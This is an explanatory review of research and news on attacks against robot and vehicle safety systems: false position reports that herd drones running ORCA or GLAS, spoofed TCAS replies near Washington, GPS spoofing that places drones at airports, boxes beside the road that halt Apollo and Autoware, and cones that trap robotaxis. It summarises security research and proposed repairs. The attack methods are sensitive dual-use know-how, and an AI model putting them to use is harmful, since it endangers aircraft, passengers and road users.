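
### The cost of looking further ahead

Bao and colleagues conclude that fully fixing the problem requires a filter that predicts future states and guarantees that a safe action will always remain. They call this an open problem, but researchers have made good progress on it for simpler robots. The controller in Safari and Hoagg's *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) always keeps a complete plan that ends in a state where the robot can remain safe, such as standing still. If it can't find a better plan, it follows the existing one to the end, so it never runs out of safe actions. In 100 trials with a ground robot, it had no safety violations, reached the goal more often than three alternatives, and needed the least computing time. The guarantee requires a known safe end state,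 an accurate model of the robot, and a safe region that doesn't change, so it doesn't apply where people are walking around.

Looking ahead takes more computation when the robot has many joints and touches things. Knoedler and colleagues used simulation to stop a seven-jointed arm from knocking over a cereal box. For each decision, their filter simulated 500 possible futures, each 100 steps long. This took 45 milliseconds on average and 66 at worst. The filter on the Fetch robot described earlier ran every 50 milliseconds, which would be just enough time for the average case but not the worst. In a separate simulated test with another arm and a box of uncertain weight, the filter kept the box safe in 92% of 50 trials. Its guarantee generally extends only as far as it simulates, and depends on the quality of the evasive manoeuvre the designer supplied.

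Researchers have already run look-ahead filters on a real G1 by using a simplified model of the robot. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (Bena, Bahati and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a rigid shape with a position and a heading. The filter replans 100 times a second, although updating its map of safe space takes 20 to 100 milliseconds on a separate computer with a graphics card. With this filter, the robot dodged a ball and turned sideways to carry a long load through a narrow gap, where a filter that ignored the robot's shape would have left it stuck. *Layered Safety* (2026) uses the same simplification and relies on a lower-level controller to follow the planned velocities.

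Modeling the robot as only a position and a heading makes it computationally feasible to look ahead and helps with walking, but such a model can't represent a bent elbow. A filter that uses it would therefore miss the arm postures that Bao and colleagues exploited. To catch them, the filter would have to predict every limb's motion and check it against a couple of hundred constraints many times a second. Bao and colleagues tested only one-step filters, so their results don't show how well SIREN would do against a filter that looks ahead.

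## Drones and aircraft that avoid neighbours and zones that are not there

Drones and aircraft often learn about their neighbours from radio messages in which each one reports its own position and velocity. Airliners broadcast these reports through a system called ADS-B, and since March 2024 drones in US airspace have had to use a similar system, Remote ID. Neither system encrypts or authenticates its messages, so a receiver can't tell whether a report is genuine. Cameras could provide a check, but Yeke and colleagues found vision sensors on only 0.8% of the drones in 32,190 flight logs from PX4, a popular open-source autopilot.

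A drone that accepts a false report will move to avoid a neighbour that isn't there. An attacker can therefore herd it without the fast chasing robot that Li and colleagues needed for their attack on a ground robot.

### How ORCA avoids a collision

ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, is a well-known rule for groups of robots that all follow it. Each robot takes a neighbour's reported position and velocity and works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. If the current relative velocity is one of these, the robot finds u, the smallest change that would prevent the collision. It makes half of this change itself and relies on the neighbour to make the other half. Its new velocity v must therefore satisfy

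(v − v_now − u/2) · n ≥ 0

where v_now is its current velocity and n is a unit vector in the direction of u. Each neighbour adds a constraint of this kind, and the robot picks the velocity closest to the one it wants that satisfies them all. This is much like the safety filter in the first section, except that ORCA counts on the neighbours to cooperate.

Suppose a drone is flying north at 2 metres per second and checks for collisions up to four seconds ahead. A false message reports a neighbour hovering 6 metres in front of it, and their centres must stay 1 metre apart. The smallest change in velocity that prevents the collision is 2 × 1/6, or 0.33 metres per second, almost directly sideways. The drone makes half of this change at once and leaves the other half to the neighbour. Because the neighbour does not exist, the drone makes half of the remaining change at each later step, until it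 has made nearly all of the change itself.

The drone turns away from the phantom, so moving the false position a few centimetres from one side of the drone's path to the other can reverse the turn. Near a building, this may decide which way round the drone goes. In an example from Yeke and colleagues, one false message sends a search-and-rescue drone round the wrong side of a block of houses and more than doubles its flight time.

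They also attacked GLAS, a newer algorithm that Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020) designed to avoid the dead ends that trap robots using rules like ORCA. A central planner with full information first solves many practice problems. A neural network then learns to imitate the planner's choices using only what a single robot can observe nearby, and a separate safety module pushes the robot away from anything too close. In simulation, robots using GLAS had a 20% higher success rate than robots using ORCA. Rivière and colleagues prove that the safety module prevents collisions, but the proof assumes that each robot knows where its neighbours really are.

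### Finding the right false message

Yeke and colleagues built a program called Raven to search for damaging false position reports. The attacker falsifies the position of one drone, the target, to affect another, the victim. They might do this by flying their own drone in the group, faking broadcasts or sending false signals to the target's satellite receiver. Yeke and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the avoidance algorithm and each drone's starting point and destination.

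Raven first simulates the flight without interference to find which drones pass close to obstacles, and when. It then tries false positions at various moments, scores each attempt by how close it comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the scores to choose the next attempt. It tests only positions that the target could have reached at its top speed and that look like ordinary satellite-navigation error.

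With five false messages, Raven found a working attack on ORCA in all ten runs for each of five goals. It did equally well against GLAS, except that it found a herding attack in only nine runs out of ten. None of these failures occurred in ten runs without false messages. Raven then looked for the smallest number of messages that would work:

| Attacker's goal | What counted as success | Fewest messages, ORCA | Fewest messages, GLAS |
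|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | The victim enters a chosen area that it would not normally visit | 1 | 3 |
| Deadlock | The victim moves less than 10 cm in five seconds | 1 | 3 |
| Delay | The victim takes more than twice as long as normal | 1 | 3 |
| Collision with another drone | The victim touches a drone other than the target | 1 | 1 |
| Collision with an obstacle | The victim touches a fixed obstacle | 1 | 1 |

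These results show how reliably Raven finds an attack when it can choose the most favourable pair of drones. When Yeke and colleagues tried all six pairings of three drones, the delay attack worked for four, and two of those needed ten messages. Timing also matters. One deadlock attack failed when the message came one or two seconds late, because the drones had already passed the obstacle.

Random false messages never caused herding, deadlock or delay, and five of them caused a collision in only 10% of runs. The humanoid filters in the previous section were much easier to defeat by chance. An attacker would therefore need a tool like Raven against these drones. Raven typically took two to four seconds to plan an attack on ORCA and two to ten minutes to plan one on GLAS. Planning an attack on GLAS might take too long if the attacker only learns the drones' destinations after take-off.

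Yeke and colleagues used three testbeds: a simple Python simulator, a more realistic simulator in which each drone ran its own copy of PX4, and three small Crazyflie drones in a 6-by-6-metre room. In the realistic simulator, a false report 12 seconds into the flight made a drone veer into the area the attacker had chosen before it returned to its route. In the Crazyflie test, the targeted drone took the longer way around an obstacle. These were single demonstrations. The false data in the Crazyflie test came from inside the group, not from a faked satellite signal.

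The results apply to research algorithms. Yeke and colleagues could not get commercial ones to test, and the three open-source autopilots they examined don't yet use neighbours' positions to avoid collisions. They did get a simulated drone stuck for more than ten seconds using an avoidance algorithm from ArduPilot, one of the three. They treat this as a sign that such autopilots are vulnerable to false data, but the obstacles and no-go zones that trapped the drone seem to have been part of the simulated scene, not false data.

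### Five flaws and their repairs

Yeke and colleagues trace the attacks to five design flaws. They suggest a repair for each but don't test any of them.

ORCA overreacts to individual messages because it can change a drone's velocity abruptly at every step, so a single false report is enough to make the drone swerve. GLAS changes course more smoothly. Smoothing the incoming reports over time would help, but it would delay the reaction to a real neighbour. If two drones are closing at 10 metres per second, a one-second delay means they get 10 metres closer before reacting.

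Both algorithms also treat the reports they receive as true. Authentication would stop outsiders from impersonating a drone, but it wouldn't stop false reports from a hostile member of the group or from a drone whose satellite receiver has been spoofed. Ground stations can locate a transmitter by comparing when its message reaches several receivers. This should detect someone broadcasting from far away, but probably not a position error of a metre or two, which changes the arrival times by only a few nanoseconds.

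Neither algorithm plans far enough ahead to detect that a small detour now will put the drone on the wrong side of a building. Planning further ahead would help, but it takes more computing and an up-to-date map.

ORCA's constraints can also conflict. If no velocity satisfies them all, ORCA picks the least dangerous velocity, which may still cause a crash. If the drones stop instead, they may block each other indefinitely. Yeke and colleagues suggest treating these situations separately, for example by giving some drones priority. But an attacker who can fake a drone's position may be able to fake its priority too.

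The remaining flaw is that GLAS probably learned from too narrow a range of situations. When Yeke and colleagues raised the drones' radius setting from 0.15 to 0.5, the drones crashed into each other. More varied training might help, especially if it included false data.

The attack is also hard to detect because the false positions look like noise. Two standard detectors raised no alarm at their normal settings. At a more sensitive setting, the better one caught 89% of the false satellite positions, but it also flagged 19% of the genuine ones, and about three in five of its alarms were false. When the false data came in messages from another drone, neither detector caught more than 41% of it, even at its best setting.

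### A false aircraft on an airliner's display

Airliners have a safeguard that these drones lack. Their traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, measures the distance to a neighbour instead of relying on a reported position. It sends a radio query and times the reply, and if the reply arrives after a time ΔT, the distance is

R = c/2 · (ΔT − 128 microseconds)

where c is the speed of light and 128 microseconds is the standard delay before the other aircraft's transponder answers. TCAS still has to trust the altitude in the reply, though. If it predicts a dangerous encounter, it first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or change how fast they are doing so. Pilots must comply immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, and some modern airliners can carry out the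 manoeuvre automatically.

Earlier attempts to fool TCAS failed because the attackers' equipment answered too slowly. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues reported the first attacks that worked in *On a Collision Course* (2024). Using certified aircraft equipment in a shielded enclosure, they made a false aircraft appear on the display and triggered resolution advisories. Their transmitter could answer 28 microseconds sooner than a real transponder, so an attacker up to 4.2 kilometres away could make the false aircraft seem to be at any distance from the target, however small. They also found that an attacker posing as a ground station could switch off resolution advisories by misusing a feature that lets controllers reduce needless alerts.

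They estimate that an airliner at cruising speed would cross those 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, giving the attacker an 80% chance of triggering a resolution advisory. But airliners usually cruise at an altitude of around 10 kilometres, beyond the range of this ground-based transmitter. The danger is greater near airports, where an aircraft approaching at 80 metres per second would take more than 50 seconds to cover the same distance. An attacker there would also have to pick out the right signals in busy airspace, whereas nothing else was using the frequency in the laboratory.

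ACAS X, a new generation of the system, may not solve the problem. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated attacks on it and estimated success rates of 44% to 79%. The aircraft deviated by an average of 590 feet (180 metres).

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded to the laboratory attacks with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025). Operators can prevent the switch-off attack by upgrading to ACAS X or a newer transponder, but CISA had no mitigation for the false-aircraft attack. It judged both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory.

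### The false alerts near Washington

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport began receiving collision alerts for an aircraft that nobody could find. A collision near the airport had killed 67 people in January.

In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from radio recordings and public flight data. Over three hours, ten aircraft received alerts, and eight of them received resolution advisories. TCAS told the pilots to descend because the intruder seemed to be above them, although some reported being only about 1,200 feet up. None of the pilots saw another aircraft, and the controllers had nothing on radar.

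Three of the eight crews broke off their landings, while the other five continued, perhaps because they were already descending. The crews had no reliable way to tell that the alerts were false. Ignoring a genuine alert can be fatal, so teaching pilots to doubt TCAS would be a dangerous fix.

The official explanation is that government counter-drone equipment caused the alerts. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025), the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed at a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing the equipment. It used the same radio band as TCAS, which the FAA had warned them against beforehand. *Flying* magazine reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day. In April, House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025)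 wrote in a letter that the FAA had traced the signal to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site and found that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits.

Longo and colleagues (2026) argue that the alerts came from a deliberately simulated aircraft. All eight aircraft detected an intruder at almost exactly the same altitude, and the measured distances don't match any single fixed location. A real aircraft following them so closely should have been visible. A transmitter on the ground that replied too early would explain the pattern. A laboratory version of this transmitter made an aircraft seem 1.9 kilometres closer than it was.

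They go too far when they say that this shows a cyberattack has already happened. They acknowledge that a counter-drone system might simulate aircraft to keep intruders out of protected airspace. Their evidence concerns how the signal worked and is compatible with the FAA's account of where the signal came from, though it makes accidental leakage between radio bands a less convincing explanation.

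In 2024, Longo and colleagues suggested that TCAS measure the vertical angle of incoming signals, since a reply from below can't come from an aircraft overhead. This check would probably have exposed the transmitter if it was on the ground. They also proposed using the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion, to check how fast the supposed aircraft is approaching. Airlines could add either check to one aircraft at a time. Authentication would need much wider adoption, and until then an attacker could pose as an older aircraft that doesn't support it.

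When aircraft receive a resolution advisory, they broadcast details that controllers could also use to look for the transmitter. Longo and colleagues designed a method for this that had a median error of 855 metres in simulation. On the Reagan data, it narrowed the source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres using only two encounters, less than an hour after the alerts began. The method assumes a single transmitter that doesn't move.

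### An airport in the wrong place

A false position can also trigger a keep-out zone. Most drones have built-in rules against flying near airports and use satellite navigation to tell whether they are near one. If someone fakes the satellite signals so that a drone's receiver places it at an airport, the drone may land or refuse to take off even though the airport is many kilometres away.

The main evidence that someone has used this method is *Above Us Only Stars*, a 2019 report by C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington. It used public data to identify 9,883 cases of false satellite-navigation signals in Russia, Crimea and Syria between February 2016 and November 2018 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Tricks GPS Signals to Hide Putin’s Location, Report Says*, 2019). According to the defence news site C4ISRNET (2019), these affected more than 1,300 civilian navigation systems in ten places,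 and the false positions were all at airports. Drivers passing the Kremlin had also seen their navigation apps place them several miles away. The Independent reported that some of the cases coincided closely with President Putin's movements.

C4ADS inferred the motive from this pattern. The Independent says the report "speculates" that the purpose was to keep drones away from Putin, while The Moscow Times says it was to hide his location. The drone explanation seems more likely because it accounts for the false positions being at airports. Interference that follows a president around could also reveal his location. But the count covers civilian navigation systems such as those on ships, so it doesn't show how many drones the signals grounded, if any.

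Later cases don't settle the question either. In the eastern Mediterranean, false signals have made aircraft receivers report positions at Beirut or Cairo airport. The senders may be trying to ground drones, but they could have chosen airports for some other reason.

Like herding an intruder, using a no-fly rule this way fails if a hostile operator removes the rule. It can also affect people who have nothing to do with drones. The signals in Russia misled ships and drivers, and the counter-drone equipment near Washington seems to have sent false alerts to airliners.

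A drone could detect the crudest version of this attack by checking whether its movements are physically possible. If its position jumps 10 kilometres in one second, the signal is almost certainly false. Raven's false positions pass this kind of check because the drone could have reached each one. The check also fails if the drone is switched on where the signals are already false, because it has no earlier position to compare. Even if a drone detects the attack, it still has no reliable position. Unless it has another way to navigate, it can safely do little more than hover or land, so the false signal still stops its mission.

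## Self-driving software stopped by objects beside the road

The drones and airliners in the previous section reacted to aircraft that weren't there. A self-driving car can also stop for real objects that aren't in its way, even when its sensors have located them correctly. Wan and colleagues were the first to search for this problem systematically, using a testing program called PlanFuzz. They studied the behavioural planner, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. They call the problem "semantic denial of service", by analogy with attacks that knock a website offline.

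### The rule that closes an empty lane

Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, checks whether the lane ahead is wide enough for the car. It starts with the full width of the lane. If there is a stationary object at the side, it adds a margin of 0.4 metres to the object's edge and subtracts whatever part of the lane this covers. The car is 2.11 metres wide by default, and Apollo treats the lane as blocked if less than that remains. With objects on both sides, the gap between them must therefore be at least

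2.11 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.91 metres

The narrowest urban lanes are about 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands just outside such a lane on each side, the rule leaves 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres, so the car stops. On a single-lane road, it stays stopped. A car driving down the middle would have 29.5 centimetres to spare on each side, which is tight but passable at low speed.

This flaw affects only lanes narrower than 2.91 metres. Even in a 2.7-metre lane, a single box can't close the lane, because it leaves 2.3 metres open. But Autoware, another open-source system, has a margin of 1.2 metres, and Wan and colleagues calculate that objects on both sides can stop it on a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide. A typical highway lane is 3.6 metres wide. In a 2.7-metre lane, the boxes can stand more than 80 centimetres from the edge and still stop Autoware.

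In simulation, Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. They also marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a car with a laser scanner through it. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it located both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. A press release from UC Irvine (2022) describes this as a test of how driverless cars react, but a person drove the car for safety reasons.

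*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom objects in the laser scanner data of a real car running Autoware, which made the car stop by itself. Better sensing might prevent those stops, but not the stops for real boxes.

### Searching for needless stops

Most tools for testing self-driving software look for collisions, which are easy to recognise. To look for needless stops, testers must first define when a stop is needless. Wan and colleagues did this with planning invariants. Each invariant specifies a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects, and what the car should do while the objects stay within those limits.

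On a single-lane road, the car should keep going if stationary objects are completely off the lane, other vehicles are following behind or keeping to the oncoming lane, and pedestrians are off the road and not heading towards it. Wan and colleagues based these limits on ordinary driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook. They wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

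PlanFuzz takes recorded drives from a simulator and adds objects at random positions around the car. If an object breaks the placement limits, PlanFuzz moves it to a permitted position. It then gives the planner the true size and position of each object, so faulty sensing can't cause a stop. It keeps the most promising arrangements, combines and alters them, and tests the new ones.

PlanFuzz also reads the numbers that the planner's code compares before it reaches a decision, because the decision stays at "go" until it suddenly changes to "stop" and so doesn't show which arrangements are promising. Suppose one box touches the left edge of a 2.7-metre lane and another stands 30 centimetres beyond the right edge. The usable width is 2.20 metres, 9 centimetres more than the car needs. Moving the right-hand box 5 centimetres closer reduces that difference to 4 centimetres, and moving it another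 5 centimetres closes the lane. The first move doesn't change the decision, but the smaller difference shows that the search is going in the right direction. PlanFuzz combines these differences across all the comparisons that affect the decision to stop, and weights each by its distance from that decision in the code.

With this guidance, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a vulnerability, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 without the step that enforces the limits. A general-purpose testing tool found no vulnerabilities in 24 hours. These times come from starting points where PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so a search of unfamiliar software would probably take longer.

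### Nine vulnerabilities

Wan and colleagues tested three planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware. They found nine vulnerabilities, and the seven in Apollo affected both versions:

| Situation | Software | What sets off the reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Objects just outside a narrow lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
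| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |
| Changing lanes | Apollo | A car following closely | No lane change |
| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | Another object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stationary vehicle | Apollo | Objects off the road | Permanent stop |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
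| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian walking away from the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Junction with a stop sign | Apollo | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |

Seven of the nine can stop the car permanently, counting the pedestrian who is walking away. Wan and colleagues tested Autoware only on lane following, so its shorter list doesn't mean it is less cautious.

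The bicycle attack exploits a rule about taking turns. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived before it. It looks for lanes within 5 metres of each bicycle, so it can mistake a bicycle parked beside the road for one waiting to cross. Apollo has a timeout, but it lets the car go only when a single vehicle or bicycle remains on the waiting list, evidently because the developers hadn't considered that two might fail to move. In simulation, two parked bicycles kept the car waiting at an empty junction.

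The lane-change rule fails because its margin extends beyond the target lane. Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car of Apollo's default width, 2.11 metres, in the middle of an adjacent lane comes within about 2.4 metres of that centre (3.5 − 2.11/2). A car following closely behind Apollo in the same lane can therefore prevent it from moving into an empty one. In simulation, this made Apollo miss its turn. A hostile driver could follow Apollo and do the same at the next turn, but an ordinary tailgater would also have this effect.

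One of the nine is probably just a programming error. Before Apollo pulls into the oncoming lane to pass a stationary vehicle, it checks whether any object hides too much of the view. The code doesn't reset its measurements between objects, so it can treat two small boxes as one wide obstruction.

### Repairs and later versions

A patch should fix the programming error. The other eight vulnerabilities are harder to repair because the margins and assumptions behind them may also prevent real collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest some repairs but don't test any.

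Their main suggestion is to vary the margin with speed, since a slower car needs less room at the sides. Any margin below 29.5 centimetres would let Apollo through the 2.7-metre lane. Driving 20 metres at 2 metres per second instead of 10 would add only eight seconds. An attacker could still delay the car with boxes but not stop it permanently.

They also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, which seems less promising. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the study's authors, says in the UC Irvine press release that cars can't tell whether someone left an object deliberately. A car doesn't need this information if it has enough room to pass.

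All seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest when Wan and colleagues wrote. Baidu had at least considered a similar fix. Its patent application *Lane Boundary and Vehicle Speed Based Nudge Decision* (Zhu, 2022) describes calculating the space for passing an obstacle from the lane and the car's speed and width, but doesn't show that Baidu added the method to Apollo. An undated blog post in Chinese, *planning模块(11)-路径规划(路径边界 障碍物)*, goes through what seems to be newer Apollo code. In that code, the planner still cuts off the path where the car wouldn't fit, but the post doesn't give the size of the margin.

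Later Autoware software responds more gradually. The Autoware Foundation's documentation for the *obstacle cruise planner* divides obstacles into those the car should follow, stop for or slow down for. Slowing down for a box beside the road would be a sensible fix, although the documentation doesn't present these categories as a response to PlanFuzz.

### Lawful driving that causes a crash

An attacker can also use ordinary-looking maneuvers to make a self-driving car drive too aggressively. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) present Acero, a program that searches for ways one car can make a nearby self-driving car break its own safety rules. They tested it on Autoware and openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead.

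The attacking car has to obey signals and speed limits, drive on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. It must also use less than 60% of its steering, throttle and braking range. These limits make the driver harder to blame, but they don't cover every traffic law. A driver who fakes a lane change to confuse another car might still be guilty of careless driving.

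At each step, Acero tries several combinations of steering and speed, and rewinds the simulation after each one. It keeps the combination that brings the victim closest to breaking a rule. For collisions, it measures this as

safety margin = (gap ÷ closing speed) − time the victim needs to stop

A victim 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 5 metres per second would reach it in four seconds. If the victim needs three seconds to stop, the margin is one second. At 10 metres, the margin is minus one second, so a crash is likely.

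Song and colleagues caused 341 violations in 7,000 simulated attempts, and 73.3% of these violations ended in a collision with another vehicle, a person or a fixed object. The attacks succeeded in 219 of 2,000 attempts on openpilot and 122 of 5,000 on Autoware. These rates don't show which system is safer, because the two systems had to follow different rules.

Song and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into 28 groups of similar manoeuvres. Thirteen groups blocked the victim's view, ten caused errors in how it identified, tracked or predicted other road users, and only five exploited the planner. In one attack, a car starts to cut in front of Autoware, then straightens up and passes a stationary police car. Autoware's software confuses the two vehicles and predicts that the police car will turn out of the way, so Autoware drives into it.

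One of the planner failures occurred because a setting that was zero by default kept Autoware from slowing down for certain obstacles. When Song and colleagues raised it to 3, the same manoeuvre no longer caused a crash. They recommend more conservative settings, whereas Wan and colleagues found that settings were already too conservative. Both can be right, because braking for an obstacle ahead is different from keeping clear of a box off the road. But a developer who responded to Acero's findings by widening every margin would probably create more of the flaws that PlanFuzz finds.

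Acero's attacks also need precise driving. With random errors of up to 5% in the attacker's controls, only about a quarter of repeat attempts succeeded. Most attacks also failed when the weather changed. The simulated victims had no automatic emergency braking, which might prevent some of these crashes on a real road. The attacks found by PlanFuzz would probably be easier to carry out, because placing a pair of boxes beside the road doesn't require precise driving.

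### Learned planners

Wan and colleagues tested planners with hand-written rules, which were standard in the industry at the time. Newer end-to-end planners learn to turn camera images into a path, so they may not contain an explicit 0.4-metre margin. They could still learn to be too cautious, for example if human drivers in the training data often stop near roadside objects.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested whether altered camera images could make four of these planners choose unsafe paths. Each planner uses a learned scoring component to pick from a set of candidate paths, with no safety filter afterwards. The attack had a 100% success rate on every planner by the paper's measure, with collision rates between 25.8% and 60.4%. The paper didn't test whether these planners also stop needlessly.

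The paper recommends adding a safety filter after the scoring component. The filter might prevent some of the collisions, but one with a large fixed margin could stop the car for boxes beside the road, as Apollo's rule does.

Planning invariants would also work for learned planners, because they concern only the objects around the car and what the car does. The distance measure would need to change, since a neural network doesn't decide through a series of readable comparisons. Wan and colleagues suggest replacing it with gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output.

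### What this means for commercial fleets

Both studies tested open-source software, so they show that experienced developers can make these mistakes, but not that any particular commercial fleet has them. Baidu's fleet has the closest link to the open-source code. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) reports that an early version of Apollo's published planner had run on dozens of Baidu's cars, covering about 68,000 kilometres. Baidu's current robotaxis may use quite different code. Some have stopped in traffic in Wuhan, but the AI Incident Database lists this as a reported system failure, not an overcautious planner.

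A flaw in one component may also matter less in a complete car. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, gives an example from Apollo. Researchers had fooled a neural network that Apollo uses to predict how other road users will move, but Apollo relies on this network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Wan and colleagues ran the complete driving software for three of their nine vulnerabilities, so the evidence for the other six comes from the planner alone. A commercial fleet may also have remote staff who can help a stuck car, so a stop that is permanent in the code might last only minutes on the road.

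Song and colleagues sent their findings to 11 companies, including Waymo and Zoox, but don't report whether any of them found the same problems. Companies could check their own planners for needless stops with fairly little effort. The code for PlanFuzz is public, and one of its authors needed less than an hour to mark the relevant decisions in the planners' source code.

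## Robotaxis blocked and trapped on city streets

People have stopped commercial driverless taxis without a testing program or any knowledge of the code. In the summer of 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group was campaigning against the expansion of Cruise and Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cruise has since lost its California permits to carry passengers and to test without a human operator.

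### Cones on the bonnet

An NPR report reposted by RallyPoint describes two people who ran up to a driverless car, put a cone on its bonnet and made sure nobody was inside. The car's side lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), the group did this dozens of times over a few months, and a car would stay still until someone removed the cone.

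Neither company answered NPR's questions about why this worked (Wyoming Public Media, 2023). The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it as an obstacle. If the software treated it as an obstacle, a safety filter like the one in the first section would have no solution. The cone is inside the safety distance, so h is negative and the filter requires the car to back away until h recovers. But the cone moves with the car, so the distance between them never changes and dh/dt stays at zero whatever the car does. The car can then only use its fallback, which is to stop and wait for help.

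A car can be stopped this way in seconds, but someone has to come and free it. Even so, a small group can't keep many cars out of service. Mission Local followed four members on bicycles on 8 July 2023, who met at around 9:30 pm and reached their third and last car at 10:40. If we guess that each car then waited half an hour for someone to remove the cone, a group working at this pace would keep an average of about 1.3 cars (3/70 × 30) out of service at a time. The campaign was more successful as publicity, with millions of views online according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

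A stopped robotaxi also blocks everyone behind it. In a post included in KSL TV's report, Safe Street Rebel joked that Cruise had trapped other drivers by stalling two of its cars at opposite ends of a block. The group blamed Cruise, so the cars presumably malfunctioned, but an adversary who can stop two robotaxis could close a street the same way.

### Cars boxed in

Waymo started carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and a man there soon began trapping its cars to throw eggs at them. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes a news report based on the police file. The man stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo and surrounds the Waymo with orange cones from his boot "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He throws the eggs, sometimes without getting out of his own car, and drives away. Waymo counts at least 30 attacks.

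*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cars treat cones as no-go areas, which this report calls keep-out zones. The Corolla blocks the way ahead, and the cones presumably close off the routes around it. A human driver could nudge a cone aside or get out and move it. The news reports don't say how long the cars stayed trapped or who removed the cones. Waymo had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 on cleaning, or less than $70 per attack if that covers all 30.

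Blocking a car is more serious when someone is inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) retells a San Francisco passenger's account of an attack late one night in May 2026. Two people battered the stationary car and shattered its windscreen while he sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, and he thought his life was in danger. The account doesn't explain why the car didn't move, but a car that must never drive into people can't go forward while someone stands in front of it.

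Stopping is usually a sensible fallback because passengers are usually safer in a stationary car than in a moving one, but here stopping kept the passenger within reach of the attackers. A car that could recognise an attack might back away slowly without endangering anyone, if the road behind were clear.

### Fifty bookings for one street

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. They all ordered a Waymo at the same time, and nobody got in, according to SFist (2025). Walz called it the world's first Waymo DDoS, a reference to attacks that overwhelm a website with simultaneous requests.

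The group relied on the rule that a robotaxi drives to its pick-up point and waits for the passenger. Each booking was allowed, but the 50 bookings together caused the trouble. Briefly's *Man Launches "World's First Waymo DDoS" by Ordering 50 Robotaxis* quotes an account saying that the cars stopped waiting after about ten minutes and each charged a $5 no-show fee, so the group paid about $250 in total.

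This time limit worked better than Apollo's rule for stop signs, which can leave a car waiting forever for two parked bicycles. But Waymo's response lasted much longer than the jam. The company stopped offering rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026), although Bedigan (2025) reported that the shutdown covered only the immediate area. Limiting how many cars can go to one dead-end street at once would probably have been enough, and would also help when 50 people leaving a party book rides they intend to take.

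### Stop, ask, send someone

When a robotaxi can't find a way to continue, it stops and contacts remote staff, who can look at the situation and help the car past it. If that fails, the company has to send a person. The Waymo described in the first section, which got stuck near traffic cones, went through all three stages.

Robotaxis can also get stuck without an adversary. In May 2026, a woman posted a video of two Waymos stopped at a traffic light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that she waited through ten green lights before calling 911, and that the cars still hadn't moved after 50 minutes, about five times as long as the cars waited in the mass booking.

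Remote staff can help only so many cars at once. If N cars stall together, each needs T minutes of help and c members of staff are free, then

time until the last car gets help ≈ N · T / c

Waymo has about 4,000 cars (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each car needs two minutes of remote help every ten hours and 20 people are on shift to provide it. The fleet would make 400 requests an hour, which would keep about 13 people busy on average. With seven to spare, the company would rarely keep a car waiting. But if 100 cars stalled at once, those seven would need about 29 minutes to get to the last one, and any car that got stuck again would have to rejoin the queue.

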